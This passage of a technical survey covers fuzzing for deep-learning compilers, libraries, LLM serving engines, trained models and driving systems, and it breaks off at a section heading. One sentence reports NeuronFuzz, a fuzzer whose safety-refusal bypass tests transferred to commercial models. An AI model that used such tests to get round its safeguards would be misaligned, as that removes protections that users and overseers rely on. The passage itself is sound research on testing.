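NNSmith saves its graphs in ONNX, a standard file format that many compilers accept, so the same specifications work for all of them. It finds out what a new compiler supports by trying to compile single-operation models with different data types. It doesn't need coverage feedback, so it also works on TensorRT, NVIDIA's closed-source compiler.

In seven months up to mid-2022, NNSmith found 72 new bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT and 10 in the PyTorch code that exports models to ONNX. Developers confirmed 58 of them. NNSmith found the exporter bugs incidentally, because it uses the exporter to write its files. Of the bugs in the compilers' own transformations, 86% needed more than one operation to trigger them, so a fuzzer that tests library functions one by one would have missed them.

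NNSmith carried over between compilers better than its advantage over rival fuzzers did. It covered 1.8 times as many branches as GraphFuzzer on ONNX Runtime, but only 1.08 times as many on TVM. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the compilers' designs. ONNX Runtime has more than 130 source files for particular patterns of operations, and varied graphs help to trigger those patterns. TVM applies general rules to broad classes of operations. Liu and colleagues also reimplemented GraphFuzzer themselves for this comparison, because its code was not public.

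NNSmith only generates operations that someone has specified. The 2022 version had specifications for 73 operations, while PyTorch has well over a thousand functions. Adding an operation usually takes little code, since 59 of the 73 took four lines or fewer, and even convolution needed only nine inequalities. But whoever writes a specification has to know the operation's rules, and a mistake would either produce invalid graphs or silently exclude valid ones.

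*Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) replaces repeated calls to an external solver with a lightweight purpose-built solver, so larger graphs take less computation to generate. It also describes HirGen, which can test how the compiler handles errors by deliberately generating graphs that break the specifications.

### Fuzzers tied to one compiler's language

*Coverage-Guided Tensor Compiler Fuzzing with Joint IR-Pass Mutation* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents Tzer, a fuzzer that alters programs in TVM's low-level representation. The paper appeared five months before NNSmith and has the same first author. Tzer picks a point in a program and determines what code is valid there. For instance, a loop condition must evaluate to true or false and may use only variables that already exist. Three of Tzer's six mutations insert, delete or replace code of any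 kind. The other three create patterns typical of tensor programs: nested loops, memory accesses and work divided among threads.

Tzer also changes the passes. It stores each program with a sequence of passes and tries a different sequence after five mutations in a row without new coverage. The full tool found 37 bugs that developers confirmed, while a version that altered only the programs found 17. Tzer had found 49 new bugs by early 2022, all in TVM.

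To port Tzer to another compiler, a developer can keep the search loop but has to write new mutations, new rules for valid programs and a new list of passes. The developer also needs a build of the new compiler that records coverage. The original Tzer has about 8,700 lines of Python. A collection of example programs seems unnecessary, because Tzer reached about the same coverage from an empty program as from 629 functions taken from real models. Liu and colleagues consider the approach general, but they tested it only on TVM and measured coverage for only one of TVM's 17 hardware targets, x86 processors.

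MLIRSmith generates programs in MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, so it suits compilers built with MLIR but not TVM, which has its own representation. WhiteFox avoids hand-written mutations by having a language model read an optimisation's source code and work out what would trigger it, so it needs access to that code.

Tzer argues that graphs are too coarse for testing a compiler thoroughly. From the same starting models, it produced 485 tests that compiled and added coverage, while the graph fuzzer LEMON produced 63. But LEMON uses only operations that leave shapes unchanged, and results from NNSmith, another graph fuzzer, suggest that this restriction was the problem. On TVM, NNSmith covered 1.4 times as many branches as Tzer. Tzer still reached 461 branches that NNSmith did not, partly because some low-level operations have no equivalent in a graph. For a compiler that accepts ONNX,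 a graph fuzzer is therefore the better first choice, and a low-level fuzzer is worth the extra work once the graph fuzzer stops finding bugs.

### Moving known bugs instead of the tool

Another approach transfers what developers have learned from old bugs, rather than the old fuzzer itself. *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (Li, Wu et al., 2024) does this for Apple's MLX, Huawei's MindSpore and OneFlow, which are too new to have a bug history of their own. Language models contain little information about such libraries, which limits fuzzers such as TitanFuzz that rely on those models.

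The tool FUTURE collects code that triggered bugs in established libraries from public bug reports. It then prompts a language model with the new library's documentation and examples to write pairs of short programs that do the same thing in the old library and the new one. It trains a model on these pairs to translate between the libraries and to write code for the new one. The trained model translates the bug-triggering code and writes new tests, and a differential test checks the results.

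FUTURE found 148 bugs in the three libraries, 142 of them previously unknown. Ten received CVE numbers, which identify publicly listed security flaws. Inputs that exposed bugs in the new libraries also revealed seven bugs in PyTorch. Li and colleagues report that FUTURE found more bugs, wrote valid code more often and covered more functions than existing fuzzers. The total of 148 includes bugs found by the fresh tests, so it does not show how much the old bugs contributed.

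Li and colleagues call FUTURE universal, but each new library still needs documentation in a usable form, a new set of program pairs and another round of training. The prompt template stays the same. Adapting FUTURE this way is much less work than writing input rules by hand for the 452 functions it targeted.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, go after silent bugs, which give a wrong result without a crash or error message. Their tool, TransFuzz, works in four steps:

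1. Extract. From 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports and their fixes, a language model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a check that exposes it.
2. Match. Another model describes what each function in the target library does. TransFuzz ranks the functions by how closely their descriptions resemble that of the faulty one.
3. Adapt. For the ten most similar functions, a model rewrites both the trigger and the check. If this reveals a bug, TransFuzz tries ten more, together with the closest relatives of the newly faulty function.
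4. Validate. A model examines each alarm and asks whether the symptoms match, whether the check would also fail on a correct function, and whether the reasons for calling the original behaviour a bug still apply.

In one successful case, the old report described a matrix factorisation that ran far slower on a GPU than on a CPU. TransFuzz found the same problem in pca_lowrank, which uses a similar algorithm. The validation step is needed because similar functions can follow different rules. One old bug made a compiled multiplication give different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz transferred the check to fmod, which computes remainders, and the validation step caught the mistake, since order is supposed to matter in fmod.

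TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, and 29% of its alarms for silent bugs were false. It also found 19 crashes in MindSpore and four in TensorFlow. Two of the TensorFlow crashes came from an old TensorFlow report, so 21 crashes transferred from PyTorch to another framework. All 19 MindSpore crashes appear in two bug reports, and some may share a cause.

Zhang and colleagues did not try to transfer silent bugs between frameworks. They explain that frameworks handle errors and run programs too differently for a check of correct behaviour to transfer reliably. Crash detection needed no changes, and TransFuzz gathers the new library's functions and documentation automatically. A person still has to decide what the new framework's correct output should be.

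Zhang and colleagues compared TransFuzz with rival tools only on PyTorch. On version 2.6, TransFuzz found 25 crashes and the best of five rivals found eight, but on version 2.2, TransFuzz found 22 and Pathfinder found 24. The choice of functions favours TransFuzz, because they deliberately included those in which it had found bugs. They left out FUTURE because it had no version for PyTorch, which shows the practical limits of a "universal" tool.

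TransFuzz relies on similar functions having similar bugs. In a sample of 100 PyTorch bug reports, the similarity of the functions and triggers correlated with the similarity of the checks that expose the bugs, with a coefficient of 0.56. This probably overstates the relationship, because one language model wrote all three descriptions of each bug from the same report and may have repeated the same words. The sample covers only PyTorch, so it cannot show whether the relationship holds between frameworks.

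### Bugs that recur and bugs that belong to one compiler

The bugs that NNSmith found give some direct evidence that the same kinds of bug recur in different systems. It found four wrong simplifications in ONNX Runtime and one in TVM. For instance, ONNX Runtime rewrites (a·A)(b·B) as (a·b)(A·B), where a and b are numbers and A and B are matrices. When B was a 1-by-1 matrix, the compiler could treat it as a number and swap it with b. NNSmith also found six bugs in how TVM handles single numbers in place of tensors, and at least one in PyTorch's exporter. After the exporter bug was reported, developers found 37 similar ones.

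Other kinds of bugs appeared only in TVM. Nine came from mixing 32-bit and 64-bit integers, which one of TVM's core developers called a "pretty fragile system", and seven came from the way TVM rearranges tensors in memory. A test for those seven would be of little use on a compiler that does not rearrange tensors in the same way.

The capture stage has different bugs. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 123 fixed bugs in TorchDynamo. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 28 caused inconsistent results and seven caused timeouts. The largest group, with 24 bugs, concerns the context in which code runs, such as exception handling and global variables. Many others involve Python objects. In one case, the compiled program ignored a programmer's definition of when two objects count as equal.

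A compiler that receives an ONNX file does not process Python objects or exceptions, so it cannot have bugs that depend on them. Fuzzers that vary only the operations in a graph, such as Reprise, have little chance of finding such bugs in PyTorch.

Eighteen TorchDynamo bugs are more likely to have counterparts in other compilers. They concern guards, the checks that decide whether the compiler can reuse code it compiled earlier. In one case, a model counted its own calls and TorchDynamo treated the counter as a constant, so it recompiled the model on every call. Any compiler that stores code specialised to particular values could make this mistake. Yuan and colleagues state that the root causes they found are common to mainstream compilers, but they studied only TorchDynamo, so this remains a prediction.

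They also had a language model write ten new tests for each of 17 kinds of bug. The 170 tests exposed 23 new bugs in PyTorch 2.10, and developers had confirmed 15 of them. Seven came from special methods that a programmer had redefined, such as the equality method. None came from guards, the most promising group for another compiler. The experiment did not compare these tests with ones written without knowledge of the root causes, so it cannot show how much that knowledge helped.

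Old bugs are a good source of tests even for the compiler that had them, because fixes often cover only the reported case. For example, developers fixed one of the newly reported exception bugs but left two others with the same cause unfixed.

### Another device or serving engine

The same graph can run different code on a new chip, because hardware libraries choose their algorithms by device and data type. A fuzzer can therefore reuse its graphs to test the new device, but a clean result on the old one is weak evidence that the new one is free of bugs. The oracle usually takes more work to adapt than the generator, because its tolerances need recalibrating. Mutations that divide work among threads, such as Tzer's, also have to follow the new device's rules.

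A serving engine runs a language model for many users at once, and some of its failures occur only when requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for two such engines, vLLM and SGLang. Each input is a timed list of events in which clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and splices lists together. It can repeat the same prompt under different loads, so a change in the answer suggests that the engine caused it.

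Small numerical differences can also change an answer, so GRIEF replays suspicious requests under controlled conditions. It finds the first token that differs and compares the log-probabilities of the old and new tokens in the replay. If these are −0.70 and −0.68 and the tolerance is 0.1, the tokens are nearly tied, so GRIEF dismisses the case. If the old token's log-probability were −6 instead, rounding would be an unlikely explanation, so GRIEF would keep the case as a probable bug.

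The most serious failures involve the KV cache, where an engine stores intermediate results for text it has already processed so that other requests can reuse them. In one test, a model correctly answered 87 to a simple sum when the request ran alone, but gave a fluent answer of 63 in all ten trials when a particular request from another user ran alongside it. In another test, a single client sending valid requests almost stopped an engine for everyone else. Only 16 of the other users' requests received a first token in 47 minutes, and the engine reported no error.

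Zhao and colleagues report 15 vulnerabilities, ten of which developers confirmed, although their breakdown by type adds up to only 13, eight in vLLM and five in SGLang. Both engines had corrupted answers, severe slowdowns and crashes. This is good evidence that the method works on more than one engine, but they did not compare it with another fuzzer or measure the effort of adding the second engine. The event lists, search loop and replay check stay the same on a new engine, but the code for sending requests and reading internal measurements must be written for each one. Each way of sharing the cache also needs its own rules for what counts as suspicious.

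### What to keep and what to rebuild

| New target | Keep | Rebuild or check |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Old bug reports, crash detection, the procedure for matching similar functions | Function calls and input rules, translated bug programs, every check of correct output |
| Compiler that accepts ONNX | Graph generator, operation specifications, search for usable weights | List of supported operations and types, missing specifications, patterns of known bugs |
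| Compiler tested through its own low-level language | Search loop that alternates between programs and passes | Mutations, rules for valid programs, list of passes, coverage build |
| Front end that reads Python | Comparison of compiled and uncompiled runs | Test programs aimed at the way this front end captures code |
| Device | Graphs, inputs and high-precision reference results | Device build, supported data types, tolerances, thread and memory mutations |
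| Serving engine | Timed event lists, search loop, replay check | Request code, internal measurements, cache rules for each serving mode |

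## Reusing tests and trained test generators on other models

A fuzzing campaign against a trained model produces a list of inputs that made the model fail. If the fuzzer learned during the campaign, it also produces a trained generator. The team can try either on a second model.

Replay means running the saved inputs on the second model unchanged. It takes one run per input and needs no further search. However, the inputs were saved because they broke the first model, and some may cause failures only because of a quirk of that model. Generator transfer means having the trained generator write new inputs for the second model without training it further. Suppose two models both miscount objects in crowded pictures, but go wrong on different pictures. Many of the saved inputs would then cause no failure in the second model, while a generator that had learned to write questions about crowded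 pictures would still find failures.

If the fuzzer observes the second model's answers and searches again, that is a new campaign and not a reuse of the old results.

### Measuring the gain over untargeted inputs

Suppose a fuzzer finds 100 altered images that one classifier gets wrong, and a second classifier also gets 30 of them wrong. The team then applies random changes of the same kind and size to the same starting images, and the second classifier gets 20% of these wrong. The gain is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5, so a saved test is 1.5 times as likely to expose a failure as a random one. Reporting only the 30% would credit the fuzzer with failures that random changes find anyway. With 100 tests, the saved tests' true failure rate on the second classifier could plausibly be from 22% to 40%, which puts the gain between 1.1 and 2.0 even if the 20% is exact.

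*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of a robot's screw detector. All three use the YOLOv11 architecture but were trained on different images. One set shows only screws, another adds objects that are not screws, and the third adds fixtures. The fuzzer, PROBE, adds a small, soft-edged patch of colour near an object and searches for faint patches that lower the detector's confidence or shift its bounding boxes. Isaku and colleagues ran PROBE and a random search on 25 test images, then replayed all the resulting patches on the other versions, including patches that had caused no failure.

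| Patches made for | Replayed on | PROBE: failures | Random search: failures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | With non-screws | 16.6% | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| Screws only | With fixtures | 0.8% | 0.1% | about 8 |
| With non-screws | Screws only | 29.8% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| With non-screws | With fixtures | 2.4% | 0.2% | about 12 |
| With fixtures | Screws only | 18.4% | 13.2% | 1.4 |
| With fixtures | With non-screws | 8.3% | 4.4% | 1.9 |

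PROBE beats random search in every row, but the largest gains occur where failure rates are lowest. In the row with a gain of 12, only 2.4% of patches cause a failure, which is little use to a tester, so a report needs both rates as well as the ratio. Transfer also depends on direction. Patches made for the fixture version, the most robust of the three, often broke the screws-only version, but the reverse almost never happened.

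The random search baseline was partly targeted. On the screws-only version, its patches failed 24.3% of the time when the search had run on that version, but only 16.0% and 13.2% when it had run on the other two. Purely random patches would fail equally often in all three cases, so the search must have kept patches partly for their effect on the model. The gain over purely random patches is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

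### Why a failure might recur

Two models may fail on the same input because they were trained on the same text or images, because they have similar architectures, or because one was derived from the other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models, this rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. In that collection, a shared architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7.

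Among the 71 models, accuracy was more strongly associated with making the same errors than sharing a developer was. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but a shared developer adds only 2 points. Failures may therefore carry over more readily between two strong models from rival companies than between a strong model and a weak one. But the measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often an input that breaks one model also breaks the other.

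Shared training text is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data as one explanation. The measure exaggerates the similarity because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from different sources. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that models from four companies make similar errors about writing systems and attributes this to shared web training text. Neither study varied the training data, so neither can separate its effect from that of similar architectures and training methods.

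There is stronger evidence that tests transfer better between models fine-tuned from the same parent. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for one language model from four test sets, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The remaining questions were hard for every model, but especially for those fine-tuned from the same parent as the filter.

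However, the filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on. Some of the failures that recur in every model may therefore be errors in the answer key, so testers should check the oracle before counting such failures as strong evidence of transfer.

Failures on very unusual inputs can persist through later training. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched for improbable strings to which a language model gives a fixed, odd reply, so that its owner could recognise stolen copies. Nearly all these replies survived fine-tuning and quantisation, and unrelated models did not give them. Tsai and colleagues explain that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles common text and barely affects its response to rare strings. But they selected the strings for durability by optimising them on several adapted versions of the model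 at once and requiring success in repeated searches. Strings from a single search, which are more like an ordinary fuzzer's saved inputs, often stopped working after fine-tuning.

### Why a failure might stay with one model

A failure does not always carry over to another model, even in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, studied a form of distillation in which the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities guide each token. They trained teachers in four model families to end a list of eight items one item early in about 20% of their outputs, but the students almost never made this error.

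The result depended on the training objective. Under forward KL, which trains the student directly on the teacher's choices, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Under reverse KL, which adjusts each choice in proportion to how often the student already makes it, the error rate rose by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL gave less protection over longer training, and one student picked up the error in three of eight runs of 210 steps. That student also picked it up within 42 steps if it already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its outputs.

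One family's students made the inherited error when they sampled their outputs at random, but not when they always chose the likeliest token. Replaying each saved input once with the latter setting would have missed the error, so testers should replay each input several times with the settings that users will have.

Separately trained models have more reasons to differ, and DeepXplore finds disagreements between them. *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair* (2026) provides indirect evidence of such differences. It describes refining a sheet of written advice for solving reasoning tasks by adding corrections for one model's remaining errors. Four models from other families scored 1.0 to 3.7 points lower with the refined sheet than with a simpler one. The paper suggests that the corrections addressed errors the other models may not share.

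### Training a question generator against one model

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingRL*, trained a generator to write questions about photographs that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, gets wrong. The generator is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and the model it trains against is the 32-billion-parameter version. Training works like this:

1. Teach the generator the format. It learns from example questions that combine 24 abilities, such as counting or judging position, with eight styles, such as paraphrase, negation or an imagined change to the scene.
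2. Pick a photograph and an ability. The generator writes several questions in different styles.
3. Put the questions to the target and score each one: 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if nobody could answer the question from the photograph. GPT-4o judges each answer five times, and a person decides if its verdicts conflict or its confidence is low.
4. Pair a question with the highest score and one with the lowest, and train the generator to prefer the first. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting version.
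5. Return to step 2 with the updated generator.

After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%, so its failure rate had risen by a factor of 2.6, from 13.42% to 34.47%.

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues stopped training and used held-out photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They compared three generators: the base model, the base model with examples of the eight styles in its prompt, and the trained version. Each generator wrote one question for every combination of photograph and ability, and the researchers did not filter the questions by the tested models' responses. People then marked the answers. The table shows the results for the trained generator's questions.

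| Answered by | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 83.86% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.71% | 21.29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.78% | 26.22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 69.58% | 30.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 67.45% | 32.55% |

The perfect human score suggests the questions were fair. Xu and colleagues report that the trained generator lowered every model's accuracy compared with both alternatives, but they publish no figures for those two generators on these models, so readers can't calculate the gain. LLaVA's failure rate of 32.55% might be three times what the untrained generator achieves, or LLaVA might be weak at such questions.

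Another comparison in the paper is most likely mislabelled, so it probably does not supply the missing baseline for GPT-4o. It gives GPT-4o's failure rate as 34.47% on the trained generator's questions and 14.67% on questions by an untrained 72-billion-parameter model with the eight styles. The first figure conflicts with the 16.14% in the table but exactly matches the failure rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the generator trained against. The paper elsewhere attributes the 14.67% to that Qwen model too. If both figures are for Qwen, training more than doubled the failure rate on the original target, but the comparison provides no evidence about GPT-4o.

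Xu and colleagues also tracked three other models during training. The failure rate on the original target rose with every round, but on the others it peaked at about the fourth round and could then fall. More training against one model can make a generator worse at testing others. They used these results to choose to stop training after four rounds, so any of these three models that also appear in the table were not strictly held out.

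The trained generator exposed some general weaknesses. Accuracy dropped sharply when a photograph contained more than five of the objects to be counted, and models tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions. They also struggled when a question added imaginary objects to the real ones. Weaknesses like these can plausibly recur in unrelated models, even when a particular question that fools one model does not fool another. All the models in the test are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

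NeuronFuzz (August 2026) is a fuzzer that targets safety refusals. The tests it developed on two open models also worked on other models, with an average success rate of 44.1% across six commercial ones.

### Using two models to choose the tests

If test inputs found on one model are too specific to it, a fuzzer could require them to affect two models. *TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) pairs an image classifier made resistant by training on adversarial examples with a weaker one that makes more mistakes. The fuzzer starts with adversarial images from a standard attack and keeps those that both classifiers label the same way. The attack has usually fooled the weaker classifier, so agreement suggests that it has fooled the resistant one too, or nearly has. This method needs no correct labels, but it can't distinguish a shared error from an attack that failed on both classifiers. DeepXplore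 instead looks for inputs on which models disagree.

TwinFuzz discards images that look too different from the originals and mutates the rest to increase

λ·S + β·H + L

Here S measures how strongly small pixel changes affect the resistant classifier, H is the uncertainty of its prediction, and L is its error. The weights λ and β set the balance between these terms. The fuzzer moves towards images for which all three are high. Finally, the resistant classifier trains on these images.

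Dai and colleagues used six datasets and nine models. Their main comparison measures the accuracy of retrained classifiers under attack, across 11 pairs of dataset and model. When the retraining images came from the DeepFool attack, average accuracy against DeepFool was 65.8%, compared with 28.6% before retraining and 46.9% for RobOT, the best competing method. When the images came from a different attack, BIM, accuracy against DeepFool was 53.6%, compared with 36.2% for RobOT, so most of the improvement remained. Without the agreement filter, accuracy when retraining and testing used the same attack fell by an average of 11 to 19 points, depending on the attack.

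TwinFuzz helped much less when the kind of picture changed. Dai and colleagues trained two classifiers on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then attacked them with art paintings. TwinFuzz improved their accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.7 points.

Dai and colleagues call their main result "generalized robustness", meaning that a retrained classifier resists attacks it did not train on. They did not replay the images on a third classifier. Inputs that fool two models may well be more likely to fool another. The agreement filter would make this easy to test, but the published results don't show whether it is true.

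### Four generators on three image collections

Even when a tester sets up a generator afresh for each model, the best generator can differ between models. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools on a small network for MNIST digits, a medium one for the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and a larger one for ImageNet photographs. DeepHunter uses coverage to guide its mutations. DeepFault changes pixels to activate units that it associates with errors. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce harmful changes in one step. SINVAD learns a compressed description of the images and searches within it.

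For each collection, every tool started from 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of these images for which the tool found at least one misclassified version.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100.0% (invalid images) |

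A team that chose a generator by its results on the digits would have picked AdvGAN over DeepFault, although DeepFault found more failures on both harder collections. DeepFault led on CIFAR-10, but its images there looked the least like the originals. SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact. Its image model could not handle large photographs and produced invalid pictures, some plain black, and the oracle counted the resulting labels as failures.

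DeepHunter appears to do equally well on the first two collections only when success is counted per starting image. The share of all its generated images that caused an error fell from 38.2% on MNIST to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on ImageNet. It compensated by making many attempts per starting image, and its running time rose from about 2 seconds per image on MNIST to 18 minutes on ImageNet. AdvGAN's time rose only from 16 seconds to one minute. Anyone who claims that a generator carries over should therefore state whether its success rate counts starting images or generated ones.

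Switching the tools to a new dataset also meant editing many files, because much of the code was not modular. For ImageNet, Mzoughi and colleagues had to change how DeepHunter reads activations and which layers it measures, adapt DeepFault to larger images, and enlarge AdvGAN's network.

The image collection, the image size and the network all differed in this comparison, so it is unclear which caused the reversals. Running the medium and large networks on the same photographs would separate the effect of the model from that of the images.

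## Fuzzing driving systems, reinforcement learning and agents

A tester can replay a saved image on another model in one run, because the image stays the same whatever a classifier outputs. A driving system steers and brakes many times a second, and each action changes what its sensors detect next. The fuzzer can only set up a scenario, such as a road, a destination and some traffic, and the rest of the test depends on what the system does. Two driving systems that start in the same scenario may therefore be in different places a few seconds later.

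A single wrong output also matters less for a driving system than for a classifier. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) ran a driving model 1,000 times for ten seconds, or 100 decisions, and forced some of the decisions to steer hard left or right. Forcing one decision never caused a collision, because the car quickly corrected its course. Forcing half of them caused a collision in only 11.5% of runs. Fuzzers for such systems therefore check outcomes, such as collisions, instead of flagging odd decisions.

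Pang and colleagues change only the start of a run, because a change halfway through could make the scene jump in a way that never happens on a road. This can make testing slow, since every test has to start from the beginning and one simulated drive can take minutes. Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), looks for near misses in runs that ended safely and makes small changes to the simulation at those points. These changes turned many of the near misses into failures.

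### DriveFuzz: scenarios scored by driving quality

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, fuzz complete driving systems in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their loop works like this:

1. Choose a seed, which is a map and a route with sunny weather and no traffic.
2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle.
3. Make several variants by changing positions, speeds, paths or the weather. Limits keep the scenario physically possible. For example, vehicles and pedestrians must start a few metres apart.
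4. Simulate each variant. A run fails if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for 60 seconds without a reason.
5. If no variant fails, keep the one with the lowest driving score and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds without a failure, move to the next seed.

The driving score is

score = −(h + c/d)

Here h counts the frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, a hard turn or a loss of grip, d is the shortest distance to another road user, and c is a weight the tester chooses. Suppose c is 10 and distances are in metres. In one variant, the car brakes hard for five frames and passes 2 metres from a pedestrian, so the score is −(5 + 5) = −10. In another, it drives smoothly but passes half a metre from the pedestrian, so the score is −(0 + 20) = −20. The fuzzer keeps the second variant, because another small change could cause a collision.

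DriveFuzz found 18 bugs in Autoware, a full driving system that several car makers use, and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler system that comes with CARLA. It also found three bugs in CARLA itself, which at first looked like driving errors. In six-hour campaigns on Autoware, the fuzzer found an average of 19 failures with the driving score and 10 without it. But the 19 failures came from only three bugs, and the campaigns started from a scenario that had already exposed one of them. The score therefore helped the fuzzer trigger a few bugs in more ways, but the experiment does not show that it helps find more bugs.

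The results are good evidence that DriveFuzz works on more than one driving system. It needs no source code, and supporting Autoware required only a 48-line script on top of the common code. The two systems also shared some weaknesses, and neither tried to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or from behind. But Kim and colleagues do not report replaying one system's failing scenarios on the other. They say DriveFuzz is portable to Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and to other simulators, but they did not test this. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a test method's effectiveness depends heavily on how the autopilot chooses between manoeuvres, so two systems may not be enough to support a general claim.

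One Autoware bug shows how much a test can depend on small details of the scenario. Autoware measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car and ignores the car's width, so the car can clip an obstacle while turning. This happened when the obstacle stood between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position. Another driving system that takes the corner slightly wider would pass the same test, even if it also ignored the car's width.

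### MDPFuzz: low reward and new sequences

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, which chooses an action in each state. MDPFuzz tests policies, including ones trained by other methods. It alters the initial state, for example the positions of the cars, and runs the policy. It keeps the altered state if the total reward is lower than before or the sequence of states is new. It more often mutates initial states for which a small change has a large effect on the reward.

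To measure novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover each region of states, p(s), and each region of consecutive pairs, p(s, s′). The density of a whole sequence is then

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

A low density means that earlier runs rarely produced similar sequences. In one example, a sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps its initial state and updates the density estimates. This raises the sequence's density to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer count as new. The calculation takes a quarter of a second regardless of how many runs the fuzzer has stored, while comparing a sequence directly with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

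In 12-hour campaigns, MDPFuzz found 598 failing sequences across five models for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. The table shows what each of the two fuzzers uses from its environment.

| Part | DriveFuzz | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Maps, routes, traffic and weather that the simulator can set | Initial states, with separate mutations and validity checks for each environment |
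| Feedback | The car's physical movements, with thresholds that are partly tuned by experiment | The environment's reward and the states it reports |
| Failure test | The simulator's sensors and a set of traffic rules | A crash or fall, defined separately for each environment |
| Tested system | Must exchange messages through ROS, a common robotics platform | Must choose the same action whenever it is in the same state |

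DriveFuzz's feedback depends on the simulator's frame rate but not on how developers trained the driving system. If the frame rate doubles, the same hard braking counts about twice as much, while the distance term stays the same. MDPFuzz depends more on the reward. If the reward does not fall as the policy approaches the kind of failure the tester is looking for, it gives the search little guidance.

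### The replication of MDPFuzz

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) tested whether MDPFuzz's novelty measure helps by comparing MDPFuzz with a simpler fuzzer that uses only the reward and the sensitivity to small changes. The original study had found that MDPFuzz did better.

Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the original code and found serious bugs in it. On one task, for instance, the fuzzer stored the final state of each run as a seed instead of the initial one. After they fixed the bugs, the simpler fuzzer found more failures on three of the original four tasks, and the full version found more only in CARLA. They suspect that the original comparison left the novelty calculation running in the simpler fuzzer, which would have slowed it down for no benefit in campaigns with a fixed time limit.

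Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers and tested them on seven tasks with 5,000 tests per campaign. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures on every task. It found 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA, although the CARLA figure comes from only three repeats. On every task except CARLA, the novelty calculation more than doubled the running time. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the novelty measure, and none consistently improved it.

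Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so reward and sensitivity seem to be useful guides. The exception was a lunar landing task in which the policy failed from only about 0.5% of initial states. The failures were clustered, which should have helped a fuzzer that mutates earlier inputs, but all three methods did equally well. The fuzzers may also miss some kinds of failure. In CARLA, random testing seemed to find a wider variety of failures, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of inputs that each consist of 406 numbers.

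### When the same scenario ends differently

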